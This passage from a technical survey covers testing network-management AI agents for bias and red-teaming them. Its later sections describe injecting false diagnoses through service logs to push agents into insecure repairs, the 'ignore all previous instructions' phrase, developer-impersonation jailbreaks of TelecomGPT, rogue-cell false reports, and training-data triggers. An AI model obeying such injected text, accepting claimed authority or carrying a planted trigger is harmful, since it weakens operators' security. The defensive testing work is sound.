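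*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this mistake can be. Five copies of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions, and each copy then reconsidered 1,040 questions on which they had disagreed. The copies changed 47% of their answers after seeing the other copies' answers, but they also changed 37% when asked to reconsider without seeing them. A tester without this second condition would have greatly overestimated the influence of the other copies. Of the answers that the copies kept when reconsidering alone, 29% switched to another copy's answer when the model could see it.

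A model's answers can also change when the same input is repeated. On a set of difficult science questions, three identical calls to the model disagreed in 22.4% of comparisons, even with its randomness setting at zero. When the session still contained the model's earlier answer, the model changed 8.8% of its answers if asked to answer again and 16.7% if asked to reconsider. Each run should therefore start in a new session that contains nothing from the earlier one.

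These rates can't be carried over from one model to another. On the main set of questions, a request to reconsider changed 12% of answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% from Qwen3-Plus. An operator has to measure the variation in its own agent, for example by running each version of each input ten times. If the agent approves a request nine times under one wording and eight times under the other, the difference may well be due to chance. Chance would be hard to accept as the explanation for nine approvals against two.

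### A worked test

Suppose a tester writes 400 pairs of inputs, each pair about a different request. The first input in each pair gives the free capacity and the second gives the used capacity. The agent makes the same decision for both inputs in 360 pairs. In 30 pairs it approves the request when given the first input and refuses it when given the second, and in 10 pairs it does the opposite.

If the wording had no effect, random variation would still change some decisions, but about equally often in each direction. The tester would expect roughly 20 changes each way. McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, measures the departure from this even split. With *b* changes in one direction and *c* in the other,

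statistic = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10.

If the wording made no difference, a result this large would occur in only about 2 of 1,000 such tests (p ≈ 0.002), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The statistic doesn't measure the size of the effect. Approvals fell by 20 across 400 pairs, or 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 8), when the capacity was described as used. If the same 40 changes had occurred among 4,000 pairs, the statistic would still be 10, but the effect would be only half a percentage point.

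The test can also miss a bias that affects different types of request in opposite ways. For example, the wording might make the agent refuse 20 more requests from broadband slices and approve 20 more from emergency slices, which would make the statistic zero. The tester can detect this by calculating the result for each type of request, and by comparing the total number of changes with the number that identical inputs produce. If identical inputs almost never lead to different decisions, 40 changes in 400 pairs need an explanation even when they cancel out.

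A result that could be due to chance doesn't prove that the agent is unbiased. With 12 changes one way and 8 the other, the statistic is 0.8 and p is about 0.37, but the data are still compatible with a loss of about 3 approvals per 100 requests. Before collecting the main data, Jhang set the smallest effect worth detecting, which was 5 percentage points for most of the probability judgements. Jhang also warns against treating a failure to find an effect as proof that there is none. An operator should set its own threshold based on how much harm a wrong refusal does.

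Pairs built from the same few scenarios are no more independent than repeated trials on one network layout, so in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) averages the repeated runs and treats each scenario as one observation. Running more tests also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which reaches 23% when an unbiased agent undergoes five tests that each carry a 5% risk. Both Kraishan and Jhang use Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of five p-values with 0.05/5 = 0.01, the next with 0.05/4, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. The framing result above would pass even the strictest threshold, 0.01.

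### Measuring the pull of an opening proposal

When the agent answers with a number, the tester can measure how far the decision moves as well as whether it changes. Chergui and colleagues model anchoring as a compromise between the agent's goal and the first number it received. The agent chooses the allocation *a* that maximises

U(*a*) − γ × d(*a*, *a*₀),

where U(*a*) is the value of the allocation, *a*₀ is the opening proposal or anchor, d is the distance between the two and γ is the strength of the pull. In the simplest version, both terms are quadratic. If *u* is what the agent would choose without an anchor, it maximises

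−(*a* − *u*)² − γ(*a* − *a*₀)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*a* = (*u* + γ*a*₀) / (1 + γ).

Each additional block in the opening proposal therefore moves the decision by γ/(1 + γ) blocks. If γ is zero, the anchor has no effect, and if γ is very large, the agent repeats it.

Suppose the agent requests an average of 36 resource blocks after an opening proposal of 20, and 44 after a proposal of 60. The anchor rose by 40 and the request by 8, so the slope is 8/40 = 0.2. Solving γ/(1 + γ) = 0.2 gives γ = 0.25. Substituting this into the formula for the first anchor gives 36 = (*u* + 0.25 × 20)/1.25, so *u*, the number of blocks the agent would request without an anchor, is 40.

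Two anchors can't show whether the linear model is right, because a straight line fits any two points. If it is right, a third anchor of 100 should lead to a request of 52. If the agent still asks for 44, the anchor's effect levels off for extreme proposals, and the linear model would overstate the harm they can do.

A later paper, *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues, 2026), calls the formula an analogy, so γ summarises the agent's behaviour and need not correspond to anything inside the model. The paper's γ of about 0.05 comes from plotting lost utility against the squared distance from the anchor, so it doesn't mean that a decision moves by 5% of any change in the opening proposal.

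They also found that a more distant anchor can do less harm. When the agents' opening demands together exceeded the available bandwidth, the rules forced them to give way, which often made them miss a delay target. An agent that opened well below its best allocation was less likely to be forced to give way. The distance between the opening proposal and the best allocation therefore doesn't reliably show how much damage anchoring does.

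### Two experiments with negotiating agents

The tutorial lists 14 biases with examples from telecommunications and tests remedies for three of them: anchoring, a preference for recent memories, and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes).

In the first experiment, the agents for a broadband slice and a delay-sensitive slice again bargain with the help of digital twins, this time over 60 MHz of radio bandwidth and with delay limits of 50 and 10 milliseconds respectively. Both agents run on a small language model with about a billion parameters. In the baseline, each agent opens with the minimum bandwidth that its twin rates as safe. In the alternative, a program draws the opening proposal at random and the agent must use it. Over 200 trials, the random proposals gave a median energy saving of about 17.5%, while the baseline never got much beyond 12%. Both methods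 kept the delay-sensitive slice within its limit. The broadband slice's delay rose from about 10 milliseconds to as much as 25, still well within its limit of 50.

Chergui and colleagues attribute the saving to weaker anchoring, but the random proposals also tended to be lower. In the published code, the broadband agent's most likely opening is about 86% of the baseline proposal, with a range of 57% to 105%. Using less bandwidth saves energy in this simulation, so lower openings could produce the saving even if anchoring were just as strong. A fairer comparison would include a fixed opening at the average of the random ones. The experiment also doesn't measure the slope, which would require varying the opening proposal while keeping everything else, including traffic, the same.

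In an earlier version of the experiment, agreements moved a median of more than 5 MHz from random openings, while fewer than 20% of baseline agreements moved more than 2 MHz. But an agent that starts from a poor random number must move further to reach a good answer than one that starts near it, so the larger movement doesn't show that agents with random openings were less anchored.

The second experiment concerns memory. One agent controls radio bandwidth and tries to save energy, while another controls the processor speed of a nearby data centre and tries to reduce delay. Both use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and can look up past negotiations in a shared memory. The modified memory ranks each past negotiation by

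score = similarity + 0.5 × e^(−age/5) + 1 if it failed,

where similarity measures how well the old situation matches the present one, and age is the number of trials since then. For example, a success from the previous trial with a similarity of 0.6 scores 1.01. A failure from ten trials ago with a similarity of only 0.4 scores 1.47 and ranks higher. The researchers compared this memory with an ordinary one and with no memory at all.

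| Memory | Successes retrieved per failure | Average age of memories | Median energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.89 | 3.3 trials | 27.4% |
| Modified | 0.91 | 10.1 trials | 38.3% |

The energy saving was 11 percentage points (40% in relative terms) higher with the modified memory than with the ordinary one, and the median delay was only 0.41 milliseconds. When the researchers removed the extra point for failures, repeated violations of the delay limit and unresolved negotiations rose by 35%. This suggests that reminding an agent of past failures helps in this simulation, although the energy and delay figures come from only 30 trials.

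The first column of figures is weaker evidence of reduced bias. The formula gives failures an extra point, so the agent inevitably retrieves more of them. If five out of six past negotiations succeeded, the ordinary memory was fairly accurate and the modified one made failure look far too common. A paired test would give the agent the same memories twice, changing only their order or dates, and check whether its proposal changed.

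Both experiments measure how much a remedy improves results in a simulation built by the researchers who proposed it. They don't show how often agents in real networks make biased decisions, or which of the 14 biases are common enough to deserve an operator's attention.

### Which biases appear in other studies

Large surveys of language models find many biases, but the results differ widely between models and tasks. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models on 220 decision scenarios. Depending on the case, between 17.8% and 57.3% of answers were consistent with one of eight human biases.

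Kraishan tested seven models from 2025, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on 30 business decisions. Each decision had a neutral version and one designed to trigger a bias, and each model answered every version ten times. All seven models showed anchoring, with an irrelevant number moving the average answer by about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. Framing moved answers by about 3.4 steps, but in the opposite direction from its effect on people. The availability effect, in which easily remembered events seem more likely, did not appear reliably. With only five decisions per bias, the study provides good evidence for anchoring and reversed framing but much weaker evidence about the other biases.

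Kraishan varied how much reasoning the models could write out before answering and found that more of it didn't reliably reduce any of the biases. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had found that reasoning models were less prone to anchoring when they negotiated prices. The results may differ because negotiators exchange several offers, while Kraishan's models made a single choice. An operator can't assume that switching to a reasoning model will remove these biases.

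Jhang's study from November 2026 includes newer models and finds much less anchoring in some of them. It measures anchoring with a slope similar to the one above, but calculated on logarithms so that questions with large and small answers count equally. A slope of 0 means the model ignores the random number, and a slope of 1 means its answer moves in proportion to it. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small slopes. Qwen3-8B, an older and much smaller model, had a slope of about 0.95. At that slope, if the correct answer was 100, random numbers of 67 and 150 would lead to answers that differed by a factor of about 2.2. The slope for gpt-oss-120b was only 0.04, so size may matter as much as age.

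Labels that marked one option as the status quo or the default also had no confirmed effect in Jhang's tests, as long as the prompt made clear that the label was chosen at random. These results are encouraging, but the anchoring questions had factual answers, and a model that has memorised them can answer without using the anchor. Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and two versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash for this reason. Anchoring may be stronger in a slice negotiation, where the model has no memorised answer to draw on.

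The same remedy can also reduce bias in one model and increase it in another. Jhang asked the models for five weighted estimates instead of one, which reduced the slope for Qwen3-8B from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised it for gpt-oss-120b from 0.04 to 0.20. Kraishan asked models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring on all five decisions, but only by about a tenth, and the result could be due to chance.

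### Other agents' opinions

Conformity can have a much larger effect than anchoring, at least in small models. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated colleagues and answered again. When the colleagues were split, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers. When all six gave the same wrong answer, this rose to an average of 62.9%, ranging from 18% for Gemma-2-9B to 96% for Qwen2.5-7B.

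Authority had a smaller effect. When colleagues were split, giving one of them a title such as "team leader" raised the share of correct answers that the models abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6%. The models also became more likely to choose whatever the titled colleague recommended, correct or not.

Following others can also correct mistakes. In Qu et al.'s study, six correct colleagues raised the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. This gain was smaller than the harm from six wrong colleagues, perhaps partly because the models already found those questions harder. Hao et al. found the opposite in GPT-4o. When at least one other copy had the right answer, helpful changes were about 9 percentage points more common than harmful ones, after adjusting for how many copies supported the model's first answer. A tester should therefore include both correct and incorrect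 opinions and count helpful and harmful changes separately.

For a stronger test, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gives each model the same wrong answer from seven unnamed participants. For comparison, people in Solomon Asch's experiment went along with a unanimous wrong majority in about 32% of the critical trials. Network agents can realistically encounter such unanimity. If seven agents read the same faulty sensor, they may all report congestion that doesn't exist, and an eighth that relies on the majority will gain no independent evidence.

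### Evidence from fault diagnosis

Most of these studies use general questions and business decisions. Riddell and colleagues studied a task closer to network operations. They ran 48,000 tests in which six open models diagnosed faults in cloud software from logs, measurements and records of calls between services. They then listed 16 reasoning failures, including anchoring, which they define as settling on one explanation too early and neglecting the alternatives. They used GPT-5, a separate model, to look for these failures in 3,073 of the written diagnoses. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 30 and largely agreed with its findings.

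Reading the model's reasoning can suggest what to test, but it can't show that an early suspicion caused a wrong diagnosis. To show that, a tester would have to give the agent the same evidence with two different initial suspicions. The models also had more basic problems. Even the best combination of model and method included the correct fault and location among its first three suggestions only 36% of the time in one system and 9% in the other. Removing the records of calls between services often improved the diagnosis, apparently because the models concentrated on those records and overlooked other connections. An operator whose agent performs this badly should improve its diagnoses before looking for subtle biases.

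### Is "cognitive bias" a useful name?

Psychological names for biases are useful because they point testers to decades of experiments they can adapt. Without research on human anchoring, few engineers would think to vary an irrelevant opening number. The names also let researchers studying different models compare their results.

But similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar cause, as *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) points out. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes anchoring as a "decision-level robustness failure" and links it to particular connections inside the models. This description fits an engineering test better because it doesn't imply human-like thought.

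The analogy can also lead testers to look for the wrong thing. Kraishan calls the list of human biases "the wrong checklist" because a tester who looks only for the human framing effect will miss a large effect in the opposite direction. McNemar's test avoids this if the tester counts changes in both directions. The checklist also leaves out differences that would hardly matter to a person, such as whether a network map is formatted as a list or as JSON. Testers who rely on it may also try human remedies, such as thinking for longer, which did not work in Kraishan's experiment.

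A test report is clearer if it describes what the tester changed and what happened, such as "the agent approved 5 percentage points fewer requests when the report gave used instead of free capacity." This wording also suggests a simple remedy that Chergui and colleagues recommend, which is to have a program convert every report to the same form before the agent reads it, so that equivalent reports become identical.

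Converting the reports to a standard form makes the decisions consistent, but not necessarily correct. If the agent refuses too many requests when reports state used capacity, and the operator makes that the standard form, the agent will consistently refuse too many. A paired test will then show no difference, because the agent never sees the other wording. Before choosing a standard form, the operator should compare the decisions under each wording with ground truth, such as which slices ran short of capacity.

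## Attacking the agent to find weaknesses

In a paired test, the tester changes one detail chosen in advance, whereas an attacker would try many, keep the ones that worked and build on them. To find the same weaknesses first, testers have to search the same way, which security engineers call red teaming. They do this on a copy of the network, where a successful attack harms nobody.

### Who the attacker is and what they can touch

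The tester starts with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants and knows, and which of the agent's inputs they can change. Attackers often don't need to break into anything, because outsiders supply much of what a network agent reads. *(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach et al., 2019) made this point early with attacks on data-driven network systems through their inputs.

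| Attacker | What they can touch | What they might want |
|---|---|---|
| A customer with an ordinary phone | The amount and timing of their own traffic | More capacity, or less for someone else |
| A company that runs one cell in a shared network | The measurements that the cell reports | More phones to serve, and more income |
| A visitor to a public website | Text that ends up in the logs | A "repair" that weakens security |
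| The supplier of another agent | Messages and proposals to the agent | A better deal for its own slice |
| The supplier of a tool | The tool's description and results | Control over the agent's actions |
| Someone with access to the training data | What the agent learns | A hidden trigger to use later |

The threat model should also specify how often the attacker can practise. Someone who buys the same commercial agent can rehearse against it thousands of times in private, while someone who faces an operator's in-house agent may get only a few attempts before an engineer notices. Testers can reasonably give their attacker more knowledge than a real one would have, because this finds more weaknesses, but they should report which attacks depend on that knowledge.

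### Searching for harmful network conditions

For a controller that sets sending rates, harmful inputs are mostly conditions on the network path, such as a sudden change in capacity. In *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019) trained a second learning program, called an adversary, to find conditions under which a protocol performs badly even though good performance is possible.

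Without that last requirement, the adversary would simply cut the link. Every controller fails on a dead link, so the tester would learn nothing about this one. A better score for the adversary is

gap = best performance possible under these conditions − the controller's performance.

The gap is zero on a dead link but positive on the 3,000 kbit/s link where the video controller Pensieve kept missing the best quality. That positive gap points to a fault engineers can repair.

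Testers can easily overstate the best possible performance, though. A program that has seen the whole trace can slow down just before the capacity drops, which no real controller can do. Testers can avoid this by comparing the tested controller with another practical one, or by limiting how abruptly the adversary may change the conditions.

In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) set limits of this kind. Their adversary is a reinforcement-learning agent that watches the network and chooses the next disturbance at regular intervals. In one set of tests, it altered the controller's reading of the shortest round-trip time by up to 50%. These tests show how heavily a controller depends on one measurement, though the researchers don't present them as a realistic attack. In the other set, the adversary changed the link's bandwidth, and the controller took its measurements as usual. The table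 shows how much of their bandwidth utilisation the controllers lost on an emulated link.

| Controller | Type | Altered delay reading | Altered bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | Learned | 3% | 7% |
| Orca | Learned | 8% | 12% |
| TCP Vegas | Hand-designed | 10% | 17% |
| BBR | Hand-designed | 15% | not tested |
| TCP Illinois | Hand-designed | not tested | 18% |
| Cubic | Hand-designed | not tested | 19% |
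| TCP LP | Hand-designed | not tested | 30% |

Both learned controllers held up better than all the hand-designed ones. Chen and colleagues found that the learned controllers make sharper adjustments, which ruled out one explanation they had considered, that learned controllers might be steadier because they adjust more smoothly. The learned controllers adapted to changes in bandwidth more precisely, while the hand-designed ones followed fixed rules. TCP LP, which gives way to other traffic at the first sign of congestion, kept backing off and left much of the link unused.

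Two controllers are not enough to show that learned controllers are generally more robust. Orca makes learned adjustments on top of an ordinary TCP controller, and Canopy builds on the same line of work by adding formal verification to training. A controller that replaces TCP's rules entirely may do worse. A small loss can also mean that the adversary didn't find the worst conditions.

The conditions the adversary finds are useful training data. After Chen and colleagues retrained Orca on them, its utilisation under attack rose from 85.49% to 91.66%. Queues didn't get longer, and performance on normal traffic changed by less than 1%. Jin and Apostolaki take a similar approach to traffic classifiers in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*. They report that research classifiers were 70.33% vulnerable to packet sequences altered by their tool, and they feed the altered sequences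 back into training.

This kind of search also finds ordinary programming errors. *AdvNet* (Sentosa, 2026) generated harmful conditions for 27 kernel implementations of sending-rate control and exposed previously unnoticed bugs in Linux. When a search finds a failure, engineers should therefore check the surrounding software before retraining the agent.

### An attacker that learns from the defender

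Agents that defend a network against intruders have an opponent by definition, but researchers have mostly tested them against attackers that follow a fixed script. Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT*, replaced the script with an attacker that learns. They used two simulated networks:

- CAGE 4 models a military network with a headquarters, two deployed networks and an undefended contractor's network, where the intruder gets in. The number of machines and their weaknesses change in every episode. Five agents defend the network together.
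- CyberWheel, in the version they used, has 15 hosts in three groups, and one agent defends it partly by placing decoys. The attacker's actions correspond to techniques that real intruders use.

The fixed attacker in CAGE 4 chooses each step from a table of set probabilities. The one in CyberWheel attacks servers in the order it discovers them. A defender trained against such an attacker can learn its attack patterns, which is a shortcut like a classifier's reliance on the time to live.

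The new attacker consists of three language models. The first summarises the logs of earlier attacks, the second plans a strategy, and the third turns the plan into a program that runs against the defender. Training changes only the planner, a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters. The planner proposes eight strategies at a time, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Strategies gain points for events in the logs, such as gaining control of a machine, and lose points for failed attempts. The simulator's original attacker still carries out the individual steps, so the planner mainly decides which targets to pursue and in what order.

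Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner for each defender, without training the defenders further. They also trained a more conventional reinforcement-learning attacker for comparison. The table shows the defender's average return, where return is the sum of its rewards over an episode. A lower return means a more successful attack.

| Defender | Fixed attacker | Conventional learned attacker | Trident | Loss under Trident |
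|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4: graph neural network | −202 | −311 | −2,084 | 930% |
| CAGE 4: H-MARL 3 (hierarchical) | −133 | −272 | −850 | 541% |
| CAGE 4: H-MARL 4 (hierarchical) | −941 | −315 | −2,242 | 138% |
| CAGE 4: MARL (independent agents) | −171 | −262 | −1,717 | 903% |
| CyberWheel: standard neural network | 4,575 | −66 | 36 | 99% |

The average loss for the four CAGE 4 defenders is 628%. A loss can exceed 100% because the formula is

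loss = (return before − return after) / |return before|

and the returns in CAGE 4 are penalties that start below zero. A defender that falls from −100 to −700 has lost 600%. The percentage depends heavily on the starting point. H-MARL 4 lost 1,301 points and H-MARL 3 only 717, but H-MARL 3 has a loss of 541% against 138% because it started closer to zero. If one averages the four returns first and then calculates the loss, the result is 376%. The returns themselves are more informative than any of these percentages.

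The defender's return also doesn't directly measure damage. In CyberWheel, the defender earns its reward when the intruder attacks a decoy. Trident's attacker learned to abandon a target after repeated failures, which suggest a decoy. This alone could remove much of the defender's reward, whether or not more real servers were compromised. A ground-truth score, such as the number of real hosts the intruder held, would show whether the damage increased.

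The results still show that a good score against a fixed attacker is weak evidence of a defender's strength, and that testing against one learned attacker is not enough. H-MARL 4 did much better against the conventional learned attacker than against the fixed one (−315 compared with −941), and a tester who tried no other attacker would have thought it robust. In CyberWheel, however, the conventional attacker did slightly more harm than Trident.

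The test attacker can also be rewarded for the wrong thing. CyberWheel's standard scoring gives both the attacker and the defender points when the attacker hits a decoy. When Masukawa and colleagues left out their own penalty for hitting decoys, both sides' rewards rose because the attacker kept collecting points from decoys. A tester therefore has to check that the attacker's score rises only when the defended network is harmed.

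These results don't measure how likely an intruder is to defeat such a defender on a real network. The attacker practiced for thousands of episodes against a defender that never changed, which few real intruders could do. But real intruders may have better tools than a 7-billion-parameter model, and they are not limited to the actions in a simulator.

### What the simulators get wrong

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) lists common flaws in such simulators, based on a workshop with 25 specialists from universities, companies and government. Several of these flaws, including fixed attackers, make a defender look stronger than it is.

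Some simulators give the defender what the participants called "magic" observations, which show exactly which hosts the intruder controls. On a real network, the defender has only alerts and logs, which arrive late and are sometimes wrong. An agent trained on magic observations has never had to judge whether an alarm is real. Hicks and colleagues praise CyberWheel for building its observations from existing detection tools.

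The way simulators handle time is another weak point. Most let the attacker and defender take turns, and the results of Bates and colleagues show how much the order of moves can affect a score. Every action also takes one step, although restoring a server can take far longer than blocking an address. Each episode ends after a set number of steps, and the network returns to a clean state. Real intruders sometimes wait months before they act, and training on short episodes doesn't reward a defender for looking for them.

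Many simulators also lack realistic ordinary users. Without them, a defender can stop intruders by blocking nearly everything, and the score won't reflect the disruption this would cause on a real network.

Artefacts of the simulator are harder to classify, because they can help either side. If a simulated attack always succeeds, or a simulated decoy behaves as no real machine would, the defender or the attacker may learn to exploit it. Some of the weaknesses a red team finds will therefore be in the simulator rather than the agent. CybORG, the software behind the CAGE challenges, has had such problems. Other researchers have found and fixed faults in the version for the second challenge, and CyberWheel's developers built their own simulator after trying to extend that version. These findings may not apply to CAGE 4.

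Hicks and colleagues recommend checking a simulator against real software on virtual machines. A red team can likewise replay each attack in an emulator before anyone changes the agent. This can take a lot of work. A British government programme tried to move a defending agent from a simulator to a system with virtual machines and real hardware, and Hicks and colleagues report some success after a significant engineering effort.

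### False explanations in the logs

Language-model agents have an additional weakness because some of the text they read comes from strangers. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that diagnose and repair faults in online services. When a visitor's request fails, the service usually logs the error together with part of what the visitor sent, such as the page address or the username. Engineers need this record to find the fault, but it also lets anyone who can reach the public website place a sentence in the logs, without a password or knowing which agent will read it.

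In the study, the sentence gave a plausible but false cause for the fault and suggested a repair that would leave the system open to attack. The failed requests themselves raised the alarm that started the agent.

The researchers tested two agents, ReAct and Flash, each with the language models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agents managed three test applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site), and the attacker had one of three goals: to add an untrusted software source, to revert to a version with known security holes, or to weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials. An attack counted as successful if the agent's final recommendation or action matched the attacker's goal. Another language model judged whether it did, and the researchers found no mistakes in a sample of 20 judgements.

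The attack succeeded in about 90% of trials. The success rate varied somewhat by model (96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1) and by application, from 97% for the social network to 82% for the booking site. The booking site recorded only the addresses of requested pages, and encoding these addresses garbled the text. When the agents using GPT-4.1 and Flash ran on a schedule instead of responding to an alarm, the attack still worked in 11 of 15 trials.

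The researchers also tried ten standard "ignore all previous instructions" commands in the easiest setting to attack, and none worked. The agent recognised about half of them as malicious. A red team that used only such commands would have concluded that the agent was safe. Microsoft's and Meta's commercial filters missed all of the false explanations, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%.

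A person who approves each repair may not catch the attack. The agents often added correct details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the server software, which made it more convincing. The study doesn't measure how often engineers would have approved the repairs.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 date from 2024 and 2025, and the difference between them suggests that newer models may resist attacks better. The study covers online services rather than routers or radio cells, but attackers probably have the same route into network agents, since network logs contain text that outsiders choose, such as the name a device sends when it joins a network.

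### A defence that removes strangers' text

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, relies on the regular structure of logs. Before the agent goes live, a program sends a harmless marker word through every public entry point of the application and then searches the logs for it. An outsider can write text wherever the marker appears. The program creates a template for each log entry that contains the marker, 228 across the three applications. Once the agent is running, the defence replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label such as "User#12" before the agent reads it. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that a single user caused a hundred errors.

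When the researchers repeated their attacks with the defence in place, none succeeded. The defence had little effect on normal work. The Flash agent with GPT-4.1 solved 18 of 36 ordinary fault-handling runs without it and 17 with it. This evidence is limited, because the 36 runs cover only 12 tasks, and the agent always failed five of them even without the defence, so its results on those couldn't get worse. The defence might also hide the cause of some faults. For example, if an unusual character in a customer's name crashes a program, the agent will see only the label.

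Pasquini and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who knows how it works. They argue that such an attacker would have trouble finding a log field that the templates miss, because the operator can inspect the application's code and the attacker usually can't. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the operator searches thoroughly and repeats the search after every software update, which can add new log fields. They acknowledge that some log entries may have no structure that a template can capture, and that the defence can't stop attacks through other inputs, such as a malicious tool. A good next test would give a red team the full list of templates and ask it to get a sentence past them.

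### False reports from a radio cell

An attacker can mislead an agent with numbers as well as with text. In *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is a company that runs one cell in an Open RAN network shared by several operators. The company earns more when its cell serves more phones. It can't directly control the application that assigns phones to cells, but it supplies some of the measurements the application relies on.

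Three xApps assign phones to cells. The first looks for phones with unusually poor service, the second predicts the service each would get from neighbouring cells, and the third moves a phone if another cell looks better. The malicious cell alters its reports so that the second xApp predicts better service than the cell can provide. The attack assumes that the company knows which method the network uses and can build a copy to practise on.

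Aizikovich and colleagues connected simulated cells and phones to the open-source software that runs xApps. With six cells and 50 moving phones, the malicious cell served an average of 4.27 phones when it sent accurate reports and 10.61 when it sent false ones, a rise of 148.5%. The paper gives this as "248.5% greater", but 248.5% is the new number as a percentage of the old one. One neighbouring cell fell from 14.34 phones to 8.21, and to 7.23 when two cells sent false reports at once.

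The results count phones but don't show how much worse the phones' service became, and they come from one small layout. The test compares the same simulated network with and without the false reports, so the difference between the two runs measures the attack's effect. This comparison is worth copying, and an operator could add a measurement of the service each phone received, taken by the phone rather than the cell.

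The attack is possible even where one company owns every cell, because an intruder could take over a cell through its supplier. The researchers also propose a false-report detector, which belongs with the monitoring of live agents. A test before release can answer the simpler question of how far a single cell's reports can shift the assignment of phones before any other measurement contradicts them.

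### What a list of prompts can show

Some red teaming consists only of asking a language model difficult questions. Bariah's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month* describes an exercise, published by the GSMA, in which testers gave 25 prompts to TelecomGPT, a language model for the telecom industry. Many of the prompts contained plausible false claims, such as about the radio frequencies a technology uses. Others asked the model to play a role or ignore its rules. Testers got past the model's safeguards by claiming to be developers, and some false technical claims led the model to give confident wrong answers.

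This test is weaker than the others because the testers judged only answers. The model had no network to change, so the test doesn't show whether a wrong answer about frequencies would lead to a wrong action. Bariah reports that general misinformation made up 43.5% of the successful prompts but gives no overall success rate. With at most 25 prompts, only 10 out of 23 gives that percentage, so perhaps 23 of the 25 succeeded, if each prompt was counted once.

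Testing a model with a list of prompts takes little effort and can suggest where to look for weaknesses in the agent. If the model accepts anyone's claim to be a developer, the red team can put the same claim in a trouble ticket in an emulated network and see whether the agent then changes a router. The team should also add new attack methods to the list as they appear, since the log study shows that testing only well-known tricks can badly underestimate the danger.

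### Triggers planted in training

An attacker with access to the training data or the model may plant a hidden trigger. The agent then behaves normally until a certain pattern appears in its input, when it makes the decision the attacker wants. For example, a security agent might isolate every compromised host except those whose traffic contains a particular value.

Ordinary tests will almost certainly miss such a trigger. If it is one specific value of a 20-bit field, a random input has about a one in a million chance of containing it, and 30,000 random trials have only a 3% chance of including it at least once. An adversary that searches for harmful conditions doesn't do much better, because it usually finds them by starting from slightly harmful ones, and an input that almost matches the trigger has no effect. A decision tree extracted from the agent won't show the trigger either, unless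 the data used to build the tree contain it.

Network agents face a version of this problem whenever operators retrain them on their own logs, because a visitor who can write to the logs, or a cell that sends false reports, can add to the next training set. Pasquini and colleagues cite earlier work by Molina-Markham and colleagues, who showed that an intruder with extensive access to a network could poison a learned defender by tampering with its telemetry. This kind of poisoning makes an agent worse in general or in certain situations, and doesn't necessarily involve a trigger.

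Since testing is so weak here, an operator has to rely mostly on controlling where the agent comes from. This means recording who supplied each part of the training data, checking that the model file hasn't changed since training, and leaving out log fields that strangers can write unless the agent needs them. If the risk justifies it, the operator can also train a second agent on data from different sources and compare the two on unusual inputs. A trigger planted in one source should affect only one of them. Like testing, this comparison works only if the inputs happen to include the trigger, so it reduces the risk without removing it.

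### Turning a weakness into a permanent test

Once a red team has found a weakness, engineers will try to fix it, and some later change may bring it back. A new language model, a retrained policy or a reworded instruction can each undo a repair that nobody remembers. Software developers deal with this by keeping a regression test, a stored case that they run again after every change. For a network agent, the steps are as follows:

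1. Save everything needed to repeat the attack: the network, the traffic, the logs, the random seeds and the version of the agent.
2. Remove whatever the attack doesn't need, so that the remaining case shows the cause.
3. Write down what counts as a pass, using ground truth rather than the agent's reward.
4. Confirm that the old agent fails the test and that some other controller or an engineer can pass it. If no one can, the test is a dead link.
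5. Add a harmless twin, which is the same case without the attack. An agent that does nothing would resist every attack, but it would fail the twin because the fault would still be there.
6. Write several variations of the attack and keep some of them away from the engineers who make the repair. Otherwise the repair may only recognise the original case.
7. Run the whole collection after every change to the agent, the model, the tools or the network.

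In the test with false explanations in the logs, the agent might pass if it restores the service without installing software from an unapproved source. The twin would have the same fault but ordinary log entries.

Language-model agents vary from run to run, so resisting an attack once is weak evidence that an agent will resist it again. To show with 95% confidence that the attack succeeds less than 5% of the time, the operator needs 59 runs with no successful attack. Because that many runs may be too expensive after every small change, an operator could run each case a few times then and all 59 times before a release.

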